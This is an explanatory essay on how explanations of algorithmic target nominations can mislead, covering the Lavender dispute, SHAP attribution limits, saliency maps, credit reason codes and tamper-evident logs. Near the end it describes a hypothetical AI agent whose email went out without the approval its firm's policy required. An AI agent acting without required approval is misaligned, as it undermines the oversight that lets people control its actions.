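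The Israeli military denies these claims. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF wrote that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The IDF (2024) repeated this position in a longer account, updated in October 2026, and added that analysts cannot treat someone as a target solely because the person is in the database. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) compared the press and military accounts and noted that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

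The two sides disagree about whether Lavender rated people at all, and no public source shows that its operators saw how much each input contributed to a rating. Such a breakdown might have led an officer to question a high rating that came mostly from a new phone and a change of address, since people in a war zone often lose phones and flee their homes. Feature attribution methods give each input a share of a model's score. The calculation is well understood, but the shares are easy to misread.

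### The Shapley value

Many attribution methods build on the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of inputs that does not contain *i*. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only those inputs. The second bracket is the amount *i* adds to the score when the model already has the inputs in *S*.

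If the inputs are added one at a time, the share of input *i* is the change in the score when *i* is added, averaged over every possible order. The shares always add up to the score with all inputs minus the score with no inputs.

The average hides whether inputs reinforce or duplicate each other. In one hypothetical case, trucks visit a building at night and the building has a new fence. Each signal alone scores 10, but together they score 80. In another, the inputs are two copies of the same informant's report, and the model gives 60 whether it has one copy or both.

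| Inputs the model has | Trucks and fence | Two copies of a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One of them | 10 | 60 |
| Both | 80 | 60 |
| **Shapley value of each input** | **40** | **30** |
| **Drop in the score if one is withdrawn** | **70** | **0** |

If the trucks are counted first, they add 10 and the fence adds 70. In the opposite order, the fence adds 10 and the trucks add 70, so each adds 40 on average. A reviewer who sees "trucks 40, fence 40" would reasonably expect the score to fall to 40 if the trucks turned out to be delivering food, but it would fall to 10. The breakdown would look the same for a model that gave 40 points to each signal by itself, so the reviewer can't tell from it that neither signal is enough alone.

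Whichever of the copied reports is added first raises the score by 60 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 30. The breakdown therefore makes one source look like two, even though this model has not counted the informant twice, since its score is 60 with one report or both.

Software with a record of the shared informant could avoid this by treating both reports as one input with 60 points.

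The exact calculation also gets slow as inputs are added, because the number of possible combinations grows from 16 with four inputs to more than a million with 20. SHAP, the most widely used family of Shapley methods, therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations, although faster exact methods exist for some types of model.

### Choosing what to compare with

The formula uses the model's score with some inputs missing, but most models can't run without all their inputs. The software has to substitute something for the missing ones, and that substitute is called the baseline.

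Suppose a model gives 2 points for every truck that visits in a week, and 20 trucks visited Building 14. The trucks contribute 40 points compared with a building that has no visits. Compared with the average building in the district, which has 15 visits, they contribute 10 points. Compared with known depots, which average 30 visits, they contribute −20. All three figures are correct for the same building and model.

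For Building 14, the most useful baseline might be a set of clinics, because the breakdown would then show what makes the building look less like a clinic and more like a weapons store. A reviewer can't tell which comparison the software made unless the screen shows it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution depends on such assumptions and that anyone who reports an attribution should also report its assumptions.

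Correlated inputs make the choice harder. Imagine a district where half the buildings have both trucks and a fence, and the other half have neither. A model gives 60 points for trucks and never looks at the fence. The average score is 30, so there are 30 points to explain for a building with both. There are two common ways to fill in a missing input:

- **Marginal:** draw the missing value from the district as a whole. The trucks get 30 points and the fence gets none. However, this involves asking the model about buildings with a fence and no trucks, which don't exist in the district.
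- **Conditional:** draw the missing value only from buildings that match what is known. A building with a fence always has trucks, so knowing about the fence raises the expected score from 30 to 60. The trucks and the fence get 15 points each, even though the model never used the fence.

Sarpong and Commey point out that the marginal and conditional approaches agree only when the inputs are independent. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that dependence between inputs can make explanations disagree even when the model just adds its inputs up. Auditors usually want to know what the software used, and the marginal approach is better for that.

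Correlation can also make a ranking of inputs unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, examines rankings of which inputs matter most to a model overall. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, retraining the model with a different random seed can reverse their order. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the attributions and reporting a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. This requires at least 25 times as much training, and the result describes the group of models rather than the one that scored the building.

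### Explaining the model or explaining the world

An attribution explains a score. If a model has learned to treat frequent changes of phone as a sign of militancy, a perfect breakdown will give many points to a new phone, whether or not militants change phones more often than other people. The breakdown can reveal a bad rule, but the reviewer has to recognise that it is bad.

Two models can make the same predictions but weigh the inputs differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In more than a third of the comparisons, their SHAP explanations ranked the inputs very differently. In one example, two models rate the same defendant as high-risk, but one explanation attributes the rating mainly to prior convictions and the other to age. Both explanations can be accurate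 because each describes a different model, and neither establishes why people reoffend.

A command that replaced its software could therefore get the same nomination with a different list of reasons, even though neither the building nor the intelligence had changed.

### When methods disagree about one model

Explanations can also conflict when the model stays the same. In 2022, Krishna, Han and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about a prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on several models. For a neural network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in closer to opposite orders than matching ones. Agreement was worse on news articles, where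 the inputs were words. It was much better when LIME and SHAP explained images in terms of the same large patches. (LIME makes slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results.)

Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

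Newer results suggest that some parts of an explanation are more stable than others. In a test on credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their top 10 inputs but ranked them differently. LIME's top input was eleventh in SHAP's list. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of recording age in bands instead of exact years. In some conditions, SHAP values changed greatly in up to 94% of cases while the model's decision stayed the same, although the ranking of the inputs barely changed.

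A statement such as "the detection and the informant's report were among the main inputs" is probably safer than "the detection contributed 41.7 points", because the decimal would make the breakdown look more precise than it is.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what anyone can infer from these shares. Suppose a reviewer wants to know how the score would respond if one input, such as the number of trucks, moved within a certain range of its current value. The reviewer has two possibilities in mind, for example that the score rises with more trucks or that it falls. The theorem has four conditions:

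1. The attribution method is complete, which means that the shares add up to the model's score minus its average score over the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model.
3. The input can take any value in an interval that contains the range. The baseline also has some probability of falling inside this interval but outside the range.
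4. The class of possible models is rich enough. For each of the two behaviours, it includes every model that follows that behaviour within the range, whatever the other inputs are, and is continuous with two linear pieces everywhere else.

Under these conditions, no test that relies only on the attributions can guarantee a better result than random guessing. More exactly, its specificity is at most 1 minus its sensitivity, with each measured on the worst-case model in the class. SHAP and integrated gradients, another popular method, are complete and linear. Neural networks of moderate size are usually rich enough to meet the fourth condition.

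An input's share of the score doesn't show whether increasing that input would raise or lower the score. In a model with one input, completeness forces the share to equal the score minus the average. If the score at 20 trucks is 80 and the average is 40, the share is +40, whether a twenty-first truck would raise the score or lower it. Similarly, two larger models can respond differently to small changes in Building 14's inputs and still give the same shares, if their behaviour on very different inputs is adjusted to make the shares match.

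The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that every SHAP explanation is useless. It also doesn't apply to a class of only linear models, where the attributions recover the model's behaviour. SHAP meets the two requirements in the theorem but can't guarantee an answer to a "what if" question. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem differently, as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

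Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks on eight ordinary datasets to see whether the problem arises in practice. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing, both at predicting which way the output would move and at detecting whether it was sensitive to an input. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

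### Heatmaps for image detectors

A single pixel means little to a reviewer, so software usually presents attributions for images as a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture. The simplest kind shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score. SmoothGrad averages this measurement over several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM highlights larger regions, using the patterns that the network detects in its later layers.

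At Building 14, a bright patch over some stacked crates could appear for reasons that have little to do with what the classifier learned. A reviewer might still feel reassured that the classifier relied on the right part of the image.

To check whether a map reflects the model or only the picture, researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map barely changes, it mostly reflects the picture. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the original version of this check found that some techniques depended only on the image. *FedXCrop* (2026) found a similar problem when it applied the check to a crop disease classifier, using 40 images. SmoothGrad's maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the final classifying layer was randomized, and 0.81 after the layers just before it were randomized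 too. Grad-CAM's correlation fell to 0.39 when only the final layer was randomized. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the check only alongside other measures because the check has known shortcomings.

Passing the random-weights check doesn't make a map useful for catching mistakes. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, another American hospital and two in Vietnam. Each classifier made 303,768 decisions. Grad-CAM maps passed the check for both classifiers. But when radiologists had marked a finding, the brightest point on the map fell inside the marked area at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists.

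Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether a map concentrated on the chest indicated that the classifier was right. At the original hospital, how concentrated the map was distinguished correct alarms from false ones no better than chance, and the classifier's own confidence did modestly better. For one of the classifiers in Vietnam, 56.6% of alarms were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%. Adding the maps to a warning system based on confidence never meaningfully improved it. In one case it made the system worse, because the relation between concentrated maps and correct answers had reversed between hospitals.

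Although medical X-rays differ from drone images, a command that uses a classifier in a new place also needs to know which individual detections to distrust. Chapagai and colleagues also show that for one common type of network, one kind of heatmap is just the score divided across the image. A reviewer who treated the score and the heatmap as two separate reasons to believe a detection would be counting the same evidence twice.

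### Measuring faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. Like a record, an explanation can be readable without being faithful. A faithful explanation can also look odd because the model used something odd.

The usual test of an explanation is deletion, which removes the inputs in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the model's score falls. If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall faster than when the inputs are removed in random order. Insertion does the reverse, starting with a blank and adding the most important inputs first. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) uses a version of deletion for mammograms that removes between 1% and 20% of the breast pixels and fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels. It runs the test once from the most highlighted pixels and once from the least, and compares the two drops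 in score.

Recent results are mixed:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), 30 sales series | The attributions clearly beat a random order on both deletion and insertion |
| *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), 17 kinds of heatmap | 12 beat a random map on edited photographs, and 8 did on fully synthetic images |
| *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), several datasets | SHAP's average insertion score was worse than random |

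The last paper proposes a competitor to SHAP, so an independent replication would be more convincing. Still, the results vary, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another. A command would have to test its own classifier on its own kind of images.

The tests have a baseline problem too. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 methods by deletion and found that the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They show that this happens even with a simple weighted sum. If the test sets a pixel to zero, the change in the score depends on the pixel's weight and brightness, but if it adds random noise, the change depends only on the weight. The two tests favour different explanations of the same model, so a supplier could choose the test that makes its product look better.

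Replacing pixels can also produce pictures unlike any the model was trained on, so the score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the crates are missing. Picard and colleagues found that existing ways of replacing pixels either left information behind or made the image unnatural.

Even a method that has passed such tests may misrepresent a particular model, because developers can manipulate attributions to hide an influential input.

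### Models that simply add up, and scores without an input

One alternative is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. In an additive model, each input contributes a number of points and the score is their total, as on the scorecards used to produce many credit reason codes. The breakdown is faithful because it is the calculation itself. Researchers call models that people can follow directly "inherently interpretable".

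A plain additive model, however, cannot represent signals that matter only in combination. The trucks and the fence, for example, score 10 each and 80 together. If all four combinations are equally common, the closest additive model starts at −15 and adds 40 for each signal. It gives a building −15 with neither signal, 25 with one and 65 with both, so it is off by 15 points every time. Adding an explicit rule, "60 extra points if both are present", fixes this and lets the reviewer see exactly what was missing from the earlier breakdown. But 20 inputs have 190 possible pairs, and a model that used most of them would no longer be easy to read.

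An additive model could combine the four items behind Building 14, but it could not replace the classifier, because adding up points for individual pixels would not recognise a building from different angles. The reviewer would still see the detection as a single line, with no view of how the classifier produced it. Copied inputs would also remain a problem, because if two reports always agree, a model can give them 30 points each or give 60 to one and none to the other, and its scores will be identical.

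The other option is to remove an input and run the model again. This answers a question a reviewer might ask, such as whether the software would still have nominated the building without the informant. However, the result depends on which inputs someone chooses to remove. In the toy case with copied reports, removing either report alone leaves the score at 60, which makes both look irrelevant, but removing both lowers it to zero. Rescoring therefore works best when the software groups items by their original source.

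There are 15 ways to remove one or more of Building 14's four items, so a computer could test them all in advance and list those that would bring the score below the nomination threshold. The number grows quickly for larger files. Bilodeau and colleagues work out a version, with guarantees, of a related test that changes inputs slightly instead of removing them. For ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of real sensitivities with no false alarms. That could be quick for a small scoring formula but very slow for a large model, and the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs.

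Rescoring also depends on the baseline, because the software must replace the missing input with something. With images, this again produces unnatural pictures. Leaving out a report is often simpler, because a system that accepts files of different lengths can run without it.

Staff can also add an item and rescore. If someone found the clinic note and added it to Building 14's file, the score should fall. If it stayed the same, that would show that the model had no way to take the note into account, which no breakdown of the original score could have shown.

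## Reason codes in credit scoring as a precedent

When an American lender turns down an application for credit, the applicant has a legal right to the main reasons. The lender gives them in an adverse action notice, often using reason codes, which are short standard statements such as "length of residence". No comparable law seems to cover target nominations, so credit is a useful example of what happens when organisations have to explain individual decisions.

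### What an applicant has a right to know

The duty to give reasons dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe its two purposes as discouraging lenders from discriminating and showing applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their applications or correct errors. According to the Federal Reserve Board (2011), a lender may state its reasons straight away or tell applicants that they have a right to ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision.

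Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to be specific, so a lender cannot say only that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score", according to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions. The targeting equivalent would be nominating a target with "high confidence score" as the only reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, gives more detailed rules in *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on this part of Regulation B. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons have to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender has to disclose a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a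 loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, without "too short". A reviewer would need that explanation, because "vehicle traffic" as a reason for nominating Building 14 could mean that the software had counted a lot of trucks or very few.

The commentary also requires that when people make the decision, the stated reasons come from what they actually reviewed. If a lender uses both a score and human judgment, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed, or from both stages if the score was borderline and a person then decided. Under this rule, a commander who saw only Building 14's summary, which read "four sources agree", could cite that summary as grounds for approval, but not the image or the informant's report.

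A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires separate disclosures. A lender that used a credit score against the applicant must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors don't count as the reasons for the denial, because the lender may have refused the loan for a reason outside the score, such as low income. An explanation of the classifier's score for Building 14 would likewise leave out the other three items.

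PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the lender must also identify the company that provided any consumer report that contributed to the denial. An applicant's rights over a rental history, for example, depend on how the lender obtained it. For Building 14, a similar rule might identify only the partner agency, as might a Directive 206 citation.

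### One applicant, three pairs of reasons

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each characteristic, and the lender approves anyone who reaches the passing score. In this invented example, the passing score is 150, the applicant has 115, and the lender names two reasons. The bold figures are the two largest shortfalls under each method:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Below the maximum | Below the average for all applicants | Below the average for those who just passed |
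|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 of 90 | **60** | 5 | 0 |
| Payment history | 50 of 100 | **50** | **35** | 5 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 25 of 70 | 45 | **30** | **20** |
| Recent applications for credit | 10 of 40 | 30 | 25 | **15** |
| **Total** | **115 of 300** | **185** | **95** | **40** |

Comparing the applicant's score with the maximum gives a short credit history and missed payments as the reasons. Comparing it with the average applicant's score gives missed payments and heavy use of credit limits. Comparing it with the scores of people who just passed gives heavy use of credit limits and too many recent applications, so the first and third comparisons have no reasons in common.

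The CFPB's commentary describes both comparisons with an average and accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. It doesn't mention measuring points below the maximum, and a lender might struggle to defend that method here because it favours the factors that offer the most points. This applicant has as many points for credit history as the people who just passed, so credit history does little to explain the denial. The choice between the two averages is harder, since the law allows both. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason.

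Shanklin and colleagues favour a comparison close to the passing standard, because the applicant wants to know why the lender said no instead of yes. The equivalent for Building 14 would be a comparison with buildings that the software almost nominated. Suppose those buildings typically had a detection, one human report and an old facility record. Building 14's second human report would then set it apart, so the duplicate would go to the top of the list, where a reviewer would be likely to question it.

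### When the scorecard is a machine-learning model

A lender can read the gaps on a scorecard from a table, but needs a separate method to divide a machine-learning model's score among its inputs. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair et al., 2022), a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, proposes comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and using Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores.

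Shanklin and colleagues show how this can leave out the most useful reason. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, as it did for the trucks and the fence, so each gets 2 and a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either item on the notice. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

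Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would fix this example, but it would miss factors that duplicate each other, like the two copies of the informant's report.

The comparison group matters with these models too. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) used simulated credit records, so each applicant's true risk was known. It explained the scores of declined applicants against a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, and then against the people in that group whose records were most like the applicant's. Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Keeping the broad sample but replacing the model with the true risk formula changed it for about 7%. The choice of comparison group therefore affected the reasons more than the model's errors did.

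In one case, chosen because the change was large, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available credit. The broad sample also averaged 53%, so credit use explained almost none of the difference and late payments were the top reason. The people with similar records had all paid late at some point but used only 27% of their credit, so credit use was the top reason when the applicant was compared with them. A lender could defend either notice as an accurate account of the same decision.

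The research group FinRegLab and two Stanford professors tested whether proprietary and open-source explanation tools could help lenders meet their legal duties. Blattner and Spiess (2023) led the empirical work. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* concludes that the tools "hold promise" and that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent use. A shorter paper from the project, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, reports that tools that automatically search for less discriminatory versions of a model can improve fairness measures.

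This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a particular notice lists the right reasons. Shanklin and colleagues note that FinRegLab judged the reasons by different criteria from theirs, and tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results. The project also involved outside companies and received funding from JPMorgan Chase, a major lender, so an independent replication would be useful.

There is also little public evidence on whether applicants understand the reasons or act on them. Researchers could follow people after a denial and record how many found an error, disputed it and later got credit. Without such a study, half a century of notices shows that organisations can produce reasons at scale, but not how often those reasons help correct a wrong decision.

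### What the law requires now

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In effect, a lender cannot lawfully use a model to deny credit unless the lender can explain the denials.

A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders' use of standard wording. Regulation B includes sample forms listing common reasons, such as insufficient income, and lenders had got used to ticking the closest one. According to The Financial Brand's *Banks: Be Prepared to Explain ‘Explainability’ of AI*, the CFPB warned lenders not to use these forms in a way that misrepresented the real reason, since newer models may draw on hundreds of variables and data outside the credit file.

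The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it would issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes required. It said guidance had often gone beyond the law but did not specifically object to either circular. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

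The circulars only interpreted existing law, so lenders still have to give accurate and specific reasons. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the statute and the official commentary did not change. A CFPB rule that took effect in July 2026 did not change the notices either. It removed Regulation B's liability for disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group (National Law Review, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). Two organisations challenged the rule in court on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

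Another 2026 rule may do more to weaken oversight of the reasons themselves. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* lists denial reasons among the items the CFPB dropped from its planned reporting scheme for small-business loans. A denial notice can help the applicant who receives it, but a regulator could compare the reasons given to thousands of applicants to see whether a lender gives different groups different reasons. A military inspector could likewise learn more from the reasons behind a thousand nominations than from the reasons for Building 14 alone, for example by counting how many nominations depended on a single informant.

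### Nobody at Building 14 gets a notice

Adverse action notices go to the person most likely to spot a mistake. An applicant who reads "late payments" may know that the loan belonged to a relative with the same name. The staff and patients of Building 14 know that it is a clinic, but they will not see the reasons for the target nomination. The reviewer who does see those reasons may know nothing about the building beyond what is in the file. Clearer reasons would help the reviewer understand the file but would not show that it is wrong.

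*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes the notices as part of a wider system that lets people challenge decisions based on inaccurate data. A command could not invite the occupants of Building 14 to challenge its intelligence without alerting anyone storing weapons there. Armed forces sometimes warn civilians before an attack, but they do it to get people out rather than to check the intelligence. A lender can wait until after a decision to explain it, because an applicant who proves an error can usually apply again. A notice sent after a strike would be useful only to investigators.

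A command could give the reasons to someone else with independent knowledge, such as the analysts who cover the town or the officers who handle the informant. The analyst who wrote the clinic note would probably object on seeing "current use: weapons store". This is closer to vetting than to consumer credit, and it would work only if the command knew whom to ask and gave them time to answer.

Lenders can see whether borrowers repay, but they usually learn nothing about the people they turned down. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, an earlier lending policy approved 69% of applicants. Those approved had a default rate of 3.3%, compared with 8.7% for all applicants. Armed forces may be unable to inspect a building after destroying it, and they see far fewer clear outcomes than a bank does, so they would find it much harder to learn which reasons tend to accompany mistakes.

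Lenders also have outside regulators. The CFPB shares its powers with the Federal Trade Commission, banking regulators and the states, so lenders were still supervised after it pulled back in 2025. The organisation that writes the reasons for a target nomination, by contrast, usually also reviews them.

A command could still adopt the rule that reasons must be specific and must be the real ones. It would have to extend the rule to weaknesses in the evidence, because a credit notice lists only what supports the lender's decision. A notice copied directly from credit scoring would list four reasons to attack Building 14, two of them from the same informant. Standard codes for weaknesses might include "one human source behind two reports", "use of building last checked nine years ago" and "no search for civilian use recorded". These would be quick to read and easy to count across nominations.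 The 2023 circular's warning would also apply, so staff would need room to write their own reason when no code fitted.

Record-keeping would transfer most easily. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that lenders must keep records of an application even if the applicant never answers a request for missing information. If a command kept records of rejected and abandoned nominations, with the reasons for each, an investigator could check whether reviewers had turned down other buildings on evidence as thin as Building 14's.

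## Tamper-evident logs and whether a record can be trusted

A command that kept the reasons for every nomination would have records that could later embarrass it. If Building 14 turned out to be a clinic, staff might be tempted to delete the analyst's note or add to the summary a caution that the reviewer never saw. Most would probably do neither, but outsiders would have to take their word for it. An edit history like Foundry's might not show whether the record had been changed, since someone with access to the settings can delete the history.

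A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes or deletions but does not prevent them. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume that one untrusted organisation writes and signs the whole log. They consider it impractical to stop that organisation from altering or destroying records it holds, so they focus on making the tampering detectable.

### From a hash to a chain

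The basic tool is the hash, a short code computed from a file's content, which some lineage tools use to track text. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly create a different file with the same hash. If an outsider has kept the hash of Building 14's file since the day of approval, the command can't later pass off a different file as the original.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) used hashes to prove when a document existed. An inventor could send a copy to a time-stamping service, but the service could read it, lose it or agree to put a false date on it. Sending only the hash keeps the content private. To prevent false dates, each new certificate includes details of the previous one. To back-date a document, a dishonest service would have to fit it into a sequence that other customers already held, so its only option would be to fake a chain of certificates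 long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

Publishing the latest hash in a newspaper also makes a record harder to forge, because a forger would have to change every surviving copy. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that a company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and describes 2018 photographs of the hash printed in the New York Times.

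In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so if someone edits entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. Correcting entry 4 breaks the link to entry 5, and so on to the end. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash after the edit. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a hash-chained record of AI agents' decisions, acknowledges that a complete rewrite by a privileged user can be detected only by checking the log against a hash stored elsewhere.

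*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes how to protect log entries on a computer that an attacker might take over. The computer and a trusted server start with the same secret key. After writing each entry, the computer replaces its key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one. An attacker who seizes the machine gets only the current key and can't work backwards to forge earlier entries, but can make the machine write anything from then on.

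This guards against tampering by an intruder better than against tampering by the command itself, so it protects the public less than it protects the command. If the organisation under suspicion set up the log, it could have saved a copy of the first key and derived all the others from it.

### Checking one entry out of a million

To check an entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to go through every link between that entry and a hash they trust. Crosby and Wallach estimate that this could take 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events. Their method needs about 3 kilobytes because it arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree.

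Suppose the log for Building 14 has eight entries:

1. Image received
2. Classifier's detection
3. Human source's report
4. Partner agency's report
5. Facility record retrieved
6. Nomination drafted
7. Summary shown to the reviewer
8. Approval

The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, covers the whole log. An inspector who holds the root wants to check that the command has handed over the real summary, entry 7. The command supplies the three hashes marked with a star:

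```
                    root
           ┌─────────┴─────────┐
        h(1–4)*             h(5–8)
                         ┌─────┴─────┐
                      h(5–6)*     h(7–8)
                                 ┌───┴───┐
                                h(7)    h(8)*
```

The inspector hashes the summary to get h(7), then combines it with h(8) to get h(7–8). Combining that with h(5–6) gives h(5–8), and combining that with h(1–4) gives the root. If the result matches the root the inspector already holds, this inclusion proof shows that the summary is entry 7 in the log. The inspector never sees the informant's report, because h(1–4) stands in for it.

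Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (roughly 2^20) needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, a common size, the proof is about 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the keeper has only added to the log since an earlier date. Suppose the inspector received a root when the log had six entries, before the summary and approval were added. That root combines h(1–4) and h(5–6). The command now supplies h(1–4), h(5–6) and h(7–8). The inspector uses the first two to rebuild the old root and all three to rebuild the new one. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. If someone had since replaced the partner agency's report, no set of hashes would produce both roots.

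Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the digital certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof. It protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). Anyone can inspect the logs, so a website's owner can look for certificates that somebody else obtained in its name. Armed forces can't open their target logs to the public in the same way.

A tamper-evident log could let different people read different parts. Schneier and Kelsey's design gives each entry a type and lets a checker decrypt only certain types, such as approvals but not informants' reports. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives every entry its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. But an auditor who obtained the master key for a batch of entries could read the whole batch.

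The content of old entries can also be erased without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the hashes, and it logs the erasure. This could suit a command that has to delete obsolete target lists. An investigator who arrived after the erasure could prove that an entry had existed but not what it contained.

### Times, signatures and photographs

A military command that sets its own clock can put any time on a log entry. A trusted time stamp comes from an outside service, which adds the time to the entry's hash and signs the result. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals records of AI agents' work with time stamps in the standard RFC 3161 format, signatures and a Merkle log.

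A stamp shows that a document existed by a certain time, but not when someone wrote it. If the clinic note had a stamp from the day before the strike, nobody could claim that an analyst invented it afterwards. If its first stamp were from the day after the strike, the note might be new or months old. Haber and Stornetta therefore advise treating a stamp only as evidence against back-dating, unless stamping is part of creating the document. Targeting software could meet that condition by stamping entries as it writes them.

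A digital signature shows whose key was used to sign a file. The analyst could sign the clinic note, the lawyer the legal advice and the commander the approval. Each signature should cover a hash of the exact version the signer had open. The reviewer's software could then warn that somebody had changed Building 14's file since the lawyer cleared it. Tamper-evident logs are mostly useful after a strike, but this check would help beforehand.

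It also matters which system records the approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside. For one email, the agent's log records a click on "confirm" in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval on file. The email therefore broke the firm's policy, which requires an approval from that server naming the recipient and the attachment. A targeting system could have the same weakness if the software that wrote the nomination also kept the only record of who approved it. Even a properly signed approval shows only that someone used the commander's key, not that the commander read the file.

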